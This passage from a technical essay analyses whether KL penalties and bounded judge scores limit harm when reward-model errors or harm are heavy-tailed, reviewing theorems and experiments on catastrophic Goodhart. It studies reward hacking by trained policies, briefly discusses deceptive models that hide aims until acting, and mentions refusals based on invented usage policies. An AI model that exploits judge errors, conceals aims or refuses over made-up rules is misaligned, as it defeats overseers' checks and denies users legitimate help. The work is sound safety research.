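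Mroueh applies the bound to language models. Earlier experiments had found that the reward gained from training or from selection grows roughly with the square root of KL, and he shows that the gain can grow no faster than that when rewards are sub-Gaussian. He also notes that reward models usually have no built-in maximum, so the simpler argument from Pinsker's inequality, which requires capped rewards, does not apply.

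In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) replace the upper bound with an exact value for the policy that maximises average reward minus β times KL. That policy's gain in reward is β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For a bell-curve reward this equals σ√(2 KL), which matches the square-root rule, although they present their result as disproving that rule. The theorem also requires the optimal policy to exist, which restricts the reward's distribution even though they describe the theorem as free of such restrictions. The optimal policy multiplies each base probability by e^(reward/β), and if the reward is heavy-tailed these products add up to infinity for every β, so the policy does not exist.

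Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues covers light tails in general. At any given KL divergence the mean is bounded, and as the KL divergence goes to zero the mean returns to its base value. They prove this by looking for the distribution with the highest mean at a given KL, but the Donsker–Varadhan bound gives the result more directly. If the tail falls at least as fast as e^(−at), the exponential average is finite for every s below a, so the rise in the mean is bounded. Setting s to √KL then makes both parts of the bound go to zero as KL does. In the light-tailed system from earlier, with a tail of e^(−t) and average harm of 1, a policy within 0.01 nats can raise average harm to at most 1.15.

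For a heavy-tailed X, the exponential average is infinite for every positive s, so the formula gives no limit. Theorem 1 shows that no such limit exists.

Some heavy tails are much heavier than others. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies values that exceed t with probability e^(−t^θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. This tail is heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. In the paper's example, a selector sees n such values, picks the largest with probability c/ln n, and otherwise picks at random. The KL divergence that measures how much the choice depends on the values stays bounded as n grows, but the expected value of the pick keeps growing, at least in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ − 1).

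So KL gives no limit here either, but the expected error grows slowly. With θ at one half, the guaranteed growth is proportional to ln n, so going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles it. A power-law tail is much more dangerous.

### Theorem 3: from errors to text

Theorem 1 compares distributions of error, but a KL penalty compares policies, which are distributions over text. As with total variation, a small divergence between the error distributions does not show that the policies are close, because a model that rephrases all its answers can be far from its old policy while its errors hardly change.

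Kwa and colleagues close this gap in Theorem 3. They treat writing a response as choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The theorem relies on two features of language models. Adding a given token to a given text always has the same result, and the reward depends only on the finished response. If the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the base policy, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the base policy below ε.

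The construction multiplies the probability of each whole response by one of the two factors from Theorem 1, depending on whether the response's reward exceeds t. Responses with the same reward keep the same relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the two policies' response distributions equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions, which Theorem 1 makes as small as required.

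A language model can produce this distribution one token at a time. After any given beginning of a response, the probability of each next token is the total new probability of the responses that continue with that token, divided by the total new probability of all responses with that beginning. Multiplying these next-token probabilities along a response gives that response's new probability.

The new policy's next-token probabilities can differ enormously from the base policy's after a beginning that leads to an extreme response. The KL divergence can still be small because it is an average over what the new policy writes. The new policy very rarely writes such beginnings, and after ordinary ones the probabilities hardly change.

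### KL per token and per response

A reported KL divergence can refer to whole responses or to single tokens, and the difference is large. The KL divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens (*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, 2025). In Theorem 3, this sum is small, so the average per token, which is never larger than the sum, is small too.

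A small divergence per token can add up to a large one over a whole response. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token response reaches 5 nats, which is enough to raise an event's probability from one in a million to 41%. If the divergence were 0.01 nats for the whole response, that probability could rise to at most 0.16%.

Capping the divergence at every token doesn't remove the dependence on length either. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves a bound for text that two models write together, where the second model takes over from the first at tokens where their next-token distributions differ too much. If the divergence stays below a cap at every token the first model writes, the whole response's divergence from the second model is at most the cap times the expected number of those tokens. The actual divergence is often far below this bound when the models are close, but the guarantee still weakens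 as responses get longer.

The estimated divergence can be even smaller than the true one. In training, developers commonly estimate the divergence between response distributions by adding up token-level estimates over sampled text, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes. Take the policy with a threshold of 10⁶ in the table. A batch of 1,000 of its responses has a 98% chance of containing no extreme one. If the estimate is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the sampled responses, such a batch gives about −0.000016 nats, while the true value is 0.00047. A developer would see no sign in that estimate that average harm had been multiplied by 17.

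### The objection that the set of outputs is finite

A language model with a maximum response length has a finite number of possible outputs. Its error therefore has a maximum and is formally light-tailed, so Theorem 1 does not apply to any real model.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. They do not say how large is sufficient, but the calculation for a single rare event gives an idea.

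Suppose that under the base policy, the probability of harm above t follows 1/t³ almost up to a maximum of one million, and outputs at the maximum have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy within 0.01 nats of the base policy can raise that probability to about 0.00031, which adds about 310 to expected harm. If the maximum is one billion and outputs there have a base probability of 10⁻²⁷, the probability can reach about 0.00019, which adds about 190,000. The limit on added harm therefore depends almost entirely on the maximum, growing about 600-fold when the maximum grows a thousandfold.

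With a fixed maximum harm, expected harm returns to its base value as KL goes to zero, as Theorem 2 requires, but KL may have to be tiny. To keep the outputs with a harm of one million from adding more than 1 to expected harm, KL must stay below about 0.000027 nats. Without knowledge of the tail, Pinsker's inequality would require a far stricter limit of two trillionths of a nat. Even the 0.000027-nat limit is about 7,000 times smaller than the divergence from keeping the better of two outputs, so it leaves very little room for training.

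Researchers in finance have tried to avoid infinite worst cases by cutting off the tails of their models at a chosen maximum. Kruse and colleagues object that this choice is still somewhat arbitrary. For an AI judge, the maximum is at least a fact about the possible outputs, but someone still has to determine it, and any error in it carries over almost in full to the limit on expected harm.

Individual outputs of a language model can be far rarer than anything in these examples. Kwa and colleagues ran an automatic search for token sequences with high rewards, and the highest-scoring one had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the chatbot Llama 2-chat. They calculate that producing it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, so a KL penalty strongly discourages making such an output common. But a policy with a divergence of only 0.01 nats could produce it about once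 in 130,000 responses. That would matter only if the sequence had an enormous error, and the rewards they found were small.

Samples from the base policy do not show how far the tail extends. In a million draws from the Pareto distribution, the largest value is typically around 100. Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose predicting the reward after training from base-policy samples alone, by giving more weight to the higher-scoring ones. This prediction is a weighted average of the sampled scores, so it cannot exceed the highest one. Suppose the probability that harm exceeds t is 1/t³, up to a maximum harm of one million. A million samples would then typically give a prediction of at most around 100, but a policy within 0.01 nats of the base policy can have a true average above 300.

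## Does heavy-tailed error lead to harm, or only to no improvement?

A policy's average score includes the judge's error, so a very high score does not show that the outputs are good. Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy close to the base policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward. They also show that this policy is no more useful than the base policy if true utility is light-tailed. Neither result shows that the policy can be arbitrarily harmful, which requires the separate premise that harm itself is heavy-tailed.

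### What Corollary 1 proves

Corollary 1 assumes that utility is light-tailed but the judge's errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed. As a policy's KL divergence from the base policy goes to zero, its average reward can go to infinity while its average utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. Theorem 3 shows that policies with this divergence and reward exist, and Theorem 2 limits how much their utility can improve.

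Suppose utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and error has the Pareto tail of 1/t³ used earlier. The policy with a threshold of 10⁶ raises average error by 24 at a KL divergence of 0.00047 nats. No policy at that divergence can change average utility by more than 0.031, so nearly all of the extra score is error.

The paper defines heavy tails by large positive values only, so if utility is light-tailed, extremely good outputs are very rare but extremely bad ones need not be. A small KL divergence therefore limits how far average utility can rise, but not how far it can fall. In the bell-curve example, both tails are light, so average utility cannot fall far either.

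For Kwa and colleagues, that is enough to count as catastrophic. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the word more strictly, calling performance catastrophic only when it falls below the baseline value, which is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. They object that theoretical work usually compares an agent with the best possible one, which cannot separate a disappointing result from a harmful one.

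To measure how far it falls, they use the orthogonal value, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value),

or in other words if the agent has destroyed at least a share η of the gap between the two. In their example of an agent moving around a grid, the baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 7 has destroyed about a tenth of the gap, and one that achieves 2 about three quarters. By this standard, a policy that is exactly as useful as the base policy is not catastrophic at all, as long as the base policy was better than no model. The developer has wasted the cost of training.

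### When harm is heavy-tailed

Theorem 1 applies to harm as well as to error. If harm is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, policies arbitrarily close to the base policy can have arbitrarily high average harm. Kruse and colleagues found a similar result for financial losses. The theorem assumes nothing about the judge, so it holds whether the judge is good or bad.

A very harmful policy need not have a high score, but if proxy reward and harm are both heavy-tailed, some policy close to the base policy is both very harmful and high-scoring. We can build one from two policies that are close to the base policy, one very harmful and the other with a very high average score, by tossing a fair coin before each response to decide which to follow. Because KL divergence is convex, the combined policy's divergence from the base policy is at most the average of the two policies' divergences. Its average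 harm is at least half that of the harmful policy. Its average score is halfway between the two policies' scores, so if the harmful policy scores badly, choosing a second policy with an even higher score makes up for it.

If harm is light-tailed, a small KL divergence limits it, however large the judge's errors are. In the earlier light-tailed system, the maximum average harm is 1.15 at 0.01 nats, about 2.4 at 0.5 nats and about 8.1 at 5 nats. Heavy-tailed judge errors could make training useless in such a system, but could not make a nearby policy extremely harmful.

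Which case applies is partly an empirical question. Marklund and colleagues think that a misaligned system would typically cause harm as a by-product rather than seek the worst possible outcome. They give the example of a player who has spent years building a city in the game Minecraft. A randomly drawn world would be a disaster for that player because it contains no city, but it almost certainly wouldn't contain the buildings the player hates most, such as giant spiders. On this view, the loss can't exceed the value of everything people have built up, but that limit is so high that it hardly restricts expected harm unless the KL divergence is tiny.

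The combined policy above is also rather artificial, because training on the score would drop its harmful half, which lowers the average score. Whether optimising the score leads to harm depends on what the highest-scoring outputs are like, and therefore on how error and utility are related.

### If error and utility are independent

Theorems 4 to 6 of Kwa and colleagues cover the case where error and utility are independent, meaning that the size of the error on an output gives no information about how good the output is. The formal statement of Theorem 4 omits this condition, but Kwa and colleagues make clear elsewhere that the theorem needs it.

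Theorem 4 concerns the policy that maximises average reward minus β times KL. If error and utility are both light-tailed and utility has no upper limit, this policy's average utility goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The policy multiplies each base probability by e^(reward/β), which equals e^(error/β) × e^(utility/β). When error and utility are independent, the error factor has the same average at every level of utility, so it cancels out of the distribution of utility. Average utility is therefore the same as if the developer had optimised utility directly with the same β. If utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the gain is 1/β.

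The argument requires the exponential averages to be finite at every β. A tail of exactly e^(−t) counts as light, but it makes the average infinite when β is below 1, so the theorem seems to require tails lighter than any exponential.

The other two theorems replace the KL penalty with a reward cut-off, t. The developer keeps only outputs whose reward exceeds t, and t grows. This changes the policy much more than a small KL divergence allows. Keeping the top share α of outputs gives a KL divergence of ln(1/α), which is 6.9 nats for the top one in a thousand.

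Theorem 5 assumes that the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent subexponential errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for it. The theorem also assumes that the tail of utility is lighter than that of the error by a factor of more than t. As the cut-off rises, average utility above it then returns to the base policy's average. Theorem 6 assumes instead that the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, and that utility has a finite mean and no maximum. Average utility above the cut-off then grows without limit.

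The difference arises because a high score is much weaker evidence of high utility when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the probability that the error exceeds t falls as 1/t³, and the cut-off is 1,000. An output with a utility of 3 needs an error above 997 to pass, and one with a utility of −3 needs an error above 1,003, so the better output is only 1.8% more likely to pass. If the error instead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then even with a cut-off of 10 the better output is about 10²⁶ times more likely to pass.

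Kwa and colleagues checked this by simulating best-of-N selection, drawing up to 65,536 candidates and keeping the one with the highest sum of utility and independent error. Utility had twice the standard deviation of the error, except in the one setting where the error had infinite variance. With bell-curve errors, utility kept rising as the number of candidates grew. In five of six settings with moderately heavy-tailed errors, utility rose at first, then began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 candidates. In the sixth, it peaked near the maximum number of candidates. With the infinite-variance error, selection never improved utility.

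*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same kind of cut-off. It uses the term "strong Goodhart" for cases where the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, and describes further optimisation in those cases as harmful. In its example with a goal between 0 and 1 and an independent power-law error, though, the average value of the goal rises, then falls back to what it was before optimisation. The harm is relative to stopping earlier, since independent errors can erase everything optimisation gained but do not push the goal below where it started.

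The goal and the error can both have power-law tails. If the goal's tail is heavier, the score becomes an almost perfect guide to the goal at the extreme. If the error's tail is heavier, the score eventually misleads, but this can take a lot of selection. In one example, it happens only at about the top one in four million.

### If they are dependent

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of utility. Earlier experiments found that optimising small reward models too hard lowers true utility, even though the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. They suspect that dependence between error and utility explains this decline, because the features that fool a judge may be undesirable. The refusals based on invented usage policies in the experiment by Liu and colleagues fit that explanation.

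Independence cannot be replaced by the weaker condition that errors average zero at every level of utility, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. Utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero unless utility lies between −1 and 1, where it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all extremely high scores then come from mediocre outputs with large errors, so the average utility of outputs that pass a high cut-off never grows large. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average as 0, but it appears to be 1, because outputs with utility near 1 need slightly smaller errors to pass than others in the noisy range, and this advantage becomes overwhelming as the cut-off rises. Their conclusion holds with either limit. If the noisy range is instead between −3 and −2, average utility approaches −2, below the base policy's average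 of 0, even though the judge is still right on average at every level of utility.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that average harm can grow without limit as the cut-off rises. In their Theorem 6, harm has an average of 1 and an exponential tail. The error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of harm, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse outputs.

This is consistent with the limit for light-tailed harm, because the KL divergence also goes to infinity. Keeping the top share α by any score cannot give a higher average harm than keeping the most harmful share α, which here gives 1 + ln(1/α). That is 7.9 for the top one in a thousand and 14.8 for the top one in a million. In the paper's construction, average harm seems to grow even more slowly, roughly as the square root of ln(1/α).

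When the error is heavy-tailed, its dependence on utility can lower utility much faster. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) describe a case where utility is never negative and averages 1, and errors tend to be larger when utility is lower. When the error's tail is 1/t³, outputs that score above 20 have an average utility of about 0.001, which is almost the lowest possible value. If the errors had the same tail but were independent of utility, the average would stay near 1 in the limit.

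They also find that dependence makes little difference when utility and error are jointly normal, provided utility varies more than the error. Otherwise, selecting for score can reduce utility. Suppose utility has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their correlation is −0.75. Each extra point of score then lowers utility by a quarter of a point on average. The best-scoring policy within 0.01 nats of the original policy loses 0.05 of utility, and the best-scoring one within 10 nats loses 1.6. But this judge's scores are negatively correlated with utility from the start, so a developer who compared some of them with human labels would probably notice.

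When a judge's scores are not normally distributed, they can predict acceptability at first and still mislead training later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) mentions an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable outputs although the reward seems to predict acceptability. Such an example is easy to construct. Suppose 80% of outputs are acceptable and score 1, 19% are unacceptable and score 0, and 1% are unacceptable but score 10. Acceptable outputs then score twice as high on average as unacceptable ones. With a KL penalty of β = 10, the optimal policy produces acceptable outputs 80.3% of the time, slightly more than the original 80%. As the penalty weakens, the share falls to 44% at β = 2 and 1% at β = 1.

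When utility and error are both heavy-tailed and may depend on each other, we can predict almost nothing about the outcome from a small KL divergence. It limits neither average, so both could rise, or error could rise while utility collapses. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave this case open. Any prediction requires assumptions about how error and utility vary together and which of the policies within the KL limit training will produce.

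### Would training find such a policy?

Kwa and colleagues have doubts about the standard set-up, in which training maximises reward minus β times KL with a fixed β. The policies in their theorems keep KL near zero, but nothing in particular would keep it there in a training run that can keep raising reward by raising KL. They think reward and KL would more likely both grow without limit, which leaves room for utility to grow as well.

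They consider failure likely in other settings, such as when a developer maximises a bounded function of the average reward, minus KL. The cap applies to the average, so individual scores remain uncapped. Once the function is close to its maximum, the developer can improve the objective further only by lowering KL. Some policies get arbitrarily close to the maximum at almost no KL, so every near-optimal policy has a KL divergence near zero, and light-tailed utility returns to the base policy's level.

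Heavy-tailed error can also lead to harm when training uses a fixed limit on KL, or a penalty that adjusts itself to keep KL near a target, which is a common design. Kwa and colleagues consider a model that can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the judge's errors, and how large those errors are. Making the errors larger raises the judge's score most, and the model can stay within the KL limit while doing so by sacrificing quality, which lowers the score only a little.

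Suppose utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the judge's error is independent of utility and has a tail of 1/t³, and divergence is limited to 0.5 nats. Using all of that divergence to improve answers raises both utility and the score by 1. Using half to improve answers and half to make errors above a million more common raises the probability of those errors to 0.7% and the score by about 10,500, while the gain in utility falls to 0.71. Using all of it on errors roughly doubles the gain in score and leaves utility unchanged. If the target is errors above a billion instead, they occur 0.9% of the time rather than 1.4%, but the gain in score is more than 600 times larger. A perfect optimiser would therefore use none of the divergence to improve answers, although an actual training run would first have to find errors that large.

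In one experiment, training did produce very large errors. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with an ordinary reward model standing in for true utility. They added an artificial heavy-tailed error to the reward model's scores, based on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty adjusted automatically towards a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" rather more than usual. Later, its answers were mostly "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion.

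The experiment shows that a KL target does not always prevent runaway reward. But the resulting policy differs from the one in Theorem 3, which behaves normally almost all the time. The error was also easy to find, because each additional "the" raised the reward slightly. A model could not find an error in such small steps if only one strange response in a trillion triggered it. Kwa and colleagues add that the result depends on the training settings, and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

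Zhang and colleagues made the rewards heavy-tailed without changing which answers the judge preferred. They raised each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign, and trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for up to 1,500 steps. As a stand-in for true utility, they used a stronger reward model that played no part in training. With a KL penalty, the relation between reward and divergence became unstable, and a higher proxy reward no longer reliably meant a higher score from the stronger model. Since the ranking of answers never changed, the size of the extreme scores must account for the difference. Training became erratic, but the results did not resemble unlimited harm.

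### Would anyone notice?

Reading a sample of outputs will probably not reveal a policy that departs from normal behaviour once in tens of thousands of responses. The rewards during training, however, should reveal it. A model can learn such a policy only if some of the extreme outputs occur during training, with rewards large enough to change the model despite their rarity, and rewards that large should stand out. The policy with a threshold of 10⁶ produces an extreme output about 16 times in a million responses, and each has an error above a million, while the average error under the base policy is 1.5. A developer would see these outputs just by logging the highest scores.

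This seems right for present methods, and it makes the failure hard to detect from behaviour alone but not undetectable. But a future model that pursued a high score as its goal, and understood how the judge computes it, might produce an extreme output for the first time after training, so the training logs would contain no warning. Later methods might also reinforce a model through internal simulations that people cannot inspect. Both possibilities are speculative, and neither describes how developers currently train models on judge scores.

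A more immediate gap is that the log records scores, and an extremely harmful output can get an ordinary score. If the judge gives the overdose the same score as the clear answer, no outlier appears. Training on those scores would then neither favor nor discourage overdoses relative to other answers with the same score.

Catastrophic Goodhart and deliberate deception can both produce a policy that almost always behaves normally and very rarely does something extreme, but their causes are different. A deliberately deceptive model would understand its situation, have aims its developers do not share, and hide those aims until acting on them was most likely to succeed. In catastrophic Goodhart, the frequency of extreme outputs depends on the tail of the reward and the KL penalty, not on whether those outputs would achieve anything. A developer can prevent the runaway reward by changing the reward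 function, but this would not by itself change a deceptive model's aims.

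## Does a bounded judge score remove the problem?

The simplest such change is to give the reward a maximum. Many AI judges already have one because they pass or fail an answer or mark it out of ten. Kwa and colleagues write that a bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

A bounded judge score removes the problem as the paper defines it. The earlier policy with a threshold of 10⁶ raised the average reward by 24 when scores were uncapped. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, it can raise the average by at most 0.000016, the probability of an extreme output, and making those outputs more extreme doesn't raise it further.

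A maximum score does not limit the error, which is the score minus the true value. If a judge gives an overdose the full score of 1 and its true value is −10,000, the error is 10,001. Heavy-tailed harm therefore still produces heavy-tailed errors, and by Theorem 1, policies close to the base policy can have arbitrarily high average harm. The best argument that a bounded score is still enough is about the policy that training aims for.

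### How far the optimum can move

The policy that maximises the average score minus β times KL gives each output the probability

base probability × e^(score/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(score/β) under the base policy and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula is old. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it from statistical physics through control theory to language models, and notes that several fields rediscovered it independently.

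If scores lie between 0 and 1, e^(score/β) is at most e^(1/β) and Z is at least 1. The optimum therefore multiplies any output's probability by at most e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove this upper limit and a lower limit of e^(−1/β) for judges that give scores and for judges that only compare pairs.

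Their subject is how much data training needs, but the consequence for harm follows directly. Average harm is a sum of probability times harm, so if no probability grows by more than some factor, average harm cannot grow by more than that factor either. This step and the calculations that follow from it are deductions from the standard formula, not published theorems. They need no cap on harm, only a finite average under the base policy. With the Pareto tail of 1/t³ used earlier, where base harm averages 1.5, the optimum's average harm is at most 4.1 when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the limit is about 33,000, which is finite but too high to be very reassuring.

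A pass/fail judge allows a much better limit. Let a be the share of the base policy's outputs that the judge accepts. Then Z = a·e^(1/β) + 1 − a, as *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) works out for automatic checkers, and the probability of each accepted output grows by a factor of

1 / (a + (1 − a)·e^(−1/β)).

This is never more than 1/a, and rejected outputs become rarer.

| Penalty β | Base pass rate a | Factor for accepted outputs | Pass rate at the optimum |
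|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.46 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.71 | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 99.995% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 957 | 96% |

If the judge already accepts half of the base policy's outputs, training to the optimum can at most double expected harm, however weak the penalty and however heavy the tail. At β = 0.1, the optimum is about 0.69 nats from the base policy, whereas other policies can have unlimited expected harm at only 0.01 nats. The optimum is safer because it raises the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so it cannot favor the worst of them.

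The limit is much weaker for a strict judge, and harm can come close to it if that judge accepts the wrong answers. In the medicine example, 1% of answers are overdoses and average harm is about 100. If the judge accepted only the overdoses, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would produce an overdose 99.5% of the time, and average harm would be about 9,950. If the judge accepted the clear answer and the overdose but rejected the muddled answer, overdoses would rise only to 1.4%, and average harm to about 141.

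The relevant pass rate is the one for each prompt, because the optimal policy reweights the answers to each prompt separately. A judge may accept half of all outputs but only one in a thousand answers to a difficult medical question. At β = 0.1, harm on that question could grow 957-fold.

For graded scores, the average score lowers the limit in a similar way. Z is at least e^(average score/β), so no probability grows by more than a factor of e^((1 − average score)/β). With an average of 0.7 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from 22,000 to 20.

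All of these limits assume a KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the base policy restricted to accepted outputs, with their probabilities multiplied by exactly 1/a. But with no penalty, every policy that produces only accepted outputs gets a perfect score, including one that always gives the most harmful accepted answer. The judge-training experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues had no KL penalty, so these limits do not apply to them.

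### Policies that are nearly optimal

Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and the same formula shows how much a near miss can matter. Call the optimum π* and take any other policy π. Solving the formula for the base probability and substituting it into the KL penalty gives

average score − β·KL(π‖base) = β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π and is the highest value the objective can take. The objective's value at π is lower than this by β times π's KL divergence from the optimal policy. This identity is standard. Zhang (2026) states it as a lemma in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses it to turn reward maximisation into imitation of the optimal policy.

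A nearly optimal policy is therefore one with a small KL divergence from π*, and Theorem 1 applies again with π* in place of the base policy. The theorem requires harm to be heavy-tailed with a finite mean under π*. Wu and colleagues' upper limit keeps the mean finite. Their lower limit keeps the tail heavy, since even an output that the judge scores 0 keeps at least e^(−1/β) times its base probability. So for any shortfall above zero, however small, and any chosen level of harm, some policy has at most that shortfall and average harm above that level. This too is a deduction from the identity and Theorem 1.

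Suppose scores are unrelated to harm, so that π* has the same Pareto distribution of harm as the base policy. Applying the change with a threshold of 10⁶ to π* raises average harm from 1.5 to about 25 but, at β = 0.1, lowers the objective by less than 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1. No developer would continue training for such a small difference.

A more ordinary shortfall allows much more. Suppose a policy's objective is 0.01 below the maximum, and some set of outputs has a combined probability of one in a million under the optimum. Those outputs could make up 0.16% of the policy's responses when β is 1, 1.2% when β is 0.1, and 9.5% when β is 0.01. A weaker penalty therefore loosens the limit on the optimum and also lets a policy move further from the optimum for the same shortfall.

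A published guarantee for imperfect policies has the same gap, because it requires the true reward to be bounded. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling* bounds how much true reward a model trained to imitate an optimum can lose by imitating it imperfectly. The bound is the range of the true reward times the total variation distance between the two policies. With a shortfall of 0.01 and β = 0.1, Pinsker's inequality allows a distance of up to 0.22, so if harm can reach a million, the bound on added harm is about 220,000. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) instead limits how far a policy falls short by assuming that density ratios are bounded. The optimum automatically satisfies such an assumption, but a trained policy may not.

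There are several reasons to expect the trained model to differ from the optimum. Zhang describes how developers train agents on outputs from older versions of the model, generated by software that computes slightly different probabilities from the training software. Common methods then clip the density ratios between versions, which biases the updates. The model may also be unable to represent the optimum. And an output with a probability of one in a billion will probably never appear in training, so its new probability depends on how the model generalises from other outputs, with no direct correction from the score.

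A high value of the objective does not guarantee low harm, but it does not follow that training will cause harm, because nothing in the argument implies that training favours harmful outputs. If training errors raise and lower the probabilities of rare outputs more or less at random, most nearly optimal policies will not be much more harmful than the optimum. I expect trouble mainly where harmful outputs share some feature with high-scoring ones, because generalisation would then raise the probabilities of both.

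*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such features. Image generators trained on how legibly they rendered a piece of text produced the text correctly, but in noisy, unrealistic pictures. *GARDO* also points out that the optimum multiplies the ratio between two outputs' probabilities by e^(difference in score/β), whatever their true quality. If a bad picture scores 0.2 more than a good one and β is 0.1, the bad picture becomes 7.4 times likelier relative to the good one. Training longer would not remove this effect, because it is a property of the exact optimum.

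### Agents that use tools

The limit of e^(1/β) also assumes that the model controls the whole output. That is true when it writes an answer, but an agent that searches the web or runs a program cannot choose the results.

In *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, Liu (2026) proves that the optimum can then multiply the probability of a sequence of events by an unlimited factor. In a simplified version of one of Liu's constructions, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to retry a task or give up, and the base policy does each half the time. A retry succeeds half the time. Success earns a score of 1, and giving up earns 0. When β is 1, the optimum retries with probability 67%, which is 1.34 times as often as the base policy. That factor applies again at every attempt, so 20 failed retries in a row become about 350 times as likely, although e^(1/β) is only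 2.7.

Now suppose each failed retry multiplies the harm by 3.5, perhaps because the agent repeats a command that damages more files each time. If harm starts at 1 and retries are unlimited, average harm is 6 under the base policy and infinite under the optimum. This growth in harm is contrived, and capping retries would keep the average finite. But the exact optimum fails here even though the score never exceeds 1 and average harm was finite before training.

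Liu also proves a limit that still holds with randomness, but the factor it allows is larger for rarer events. If the agent can reach only a fixed number of states, the factor again has a fixed maximum, though that maximum grows very quickly with the number of states. For heavy-tailed harm, the rarest events matter most, so this limit is much less useful than the one for written answers.

### Clipping and rescaling

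A developer whose reward model has no maximum score can impose one by clipping, which raises scores below a chosen minimum to that minimum and lowers scores above a chosen maximum to that maximum. Kwa and colleagues think this can be harmless when the reward was never exactly what the developer wanted. In reinforcement learning on Atari video games, researchers clip each change in the game's score to between −1 and 1. Gains of 10 and 1,000 points then give the agent the same reward, but it can still learn to play, and the worst outcome is a lost game.

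Their contrasting example is an agent that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and the agent's owner cares about the large gains and losses. Suppose one strategy earns 0.5 every day, while another earns 1 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses 10,000 on the remaining day. The second loses about 9 a day on average. Clipping each day's return to between −1 and 1 raises its average to 0.998, so it looks about twice as good as the first strategy, which still averages 0.5.

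A pass/fail judge clips scores in the same way. It gives 0 to both a muddled answer and one that recommends an overdose, so even when it catches both failures, training discourages the second no more strongly than the first.

Rescaling scores does less than clipping them. Dividing every score by ten does not remove a heavy tail, and if the developer also divides β by ten, the optimum does not change. The limits above depend on the range of scores divided by β. With β = 1, the largest possible factor is e⁹, or about 8,100, for a judge that scores from 1 to 10, and e, or about 2.7, for a judge that scores from 0 to 1.

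A bound's effect also depends on whether the developer applies it to each score or only to the average. Kwa and colleagues warn about an objective that bounds only the average. The earlier policy with a threshold of 10¹⁰ raises the average reward from 1.5 to about 150, at a KL divergence of only 0.0000005 nats. The logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the developer applies it to the average reward, the result rises from 0.82 to almost exactly 1. If the developer instead applies it to each output's reward before averaging, the same policy gains at most 0.00000001. At β = 0.1 the KL penalty is five times that maximum gain, so the policy now lowers the objective.

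A compromise is to cap scores only from above. Dymetman notes that the formula for the optimum needs no lower bound on the reward. Suppose the score is quality, which is at most 1, minus harm, which has no cap. If the base policy's average score is 0.65, any policy that does at least as well on the full objective also has an average score of at least 0.65, so its average harm is at most 0.35. This guarantee holds for every such policy, not just the optimum, so it is stronger than any that a score between 0 and 1 can give. However, very large negative scores might make training unstable, as heavy-tailed rewards did in the experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues. The guarantee also covers only the harm that the judge subtracts, so it doesn't cover an answer with an overdose that the judge mistakes for a good one.

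## Which limits on a policy do control severity?

To control harm that the judge misses, a limit has to restrict the policy itself, regardless of the judge's scores. Limits on total variation and KL divergence are too weak when harm is heavy-tailed, because both can stay small while a rare output becomes many times more likely. Limits on chi-squared divergence, Rényi divergence or the density ratio are stricter, and each bounds average harm for a wider range of harm distributions.

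### How far a rare event can grow

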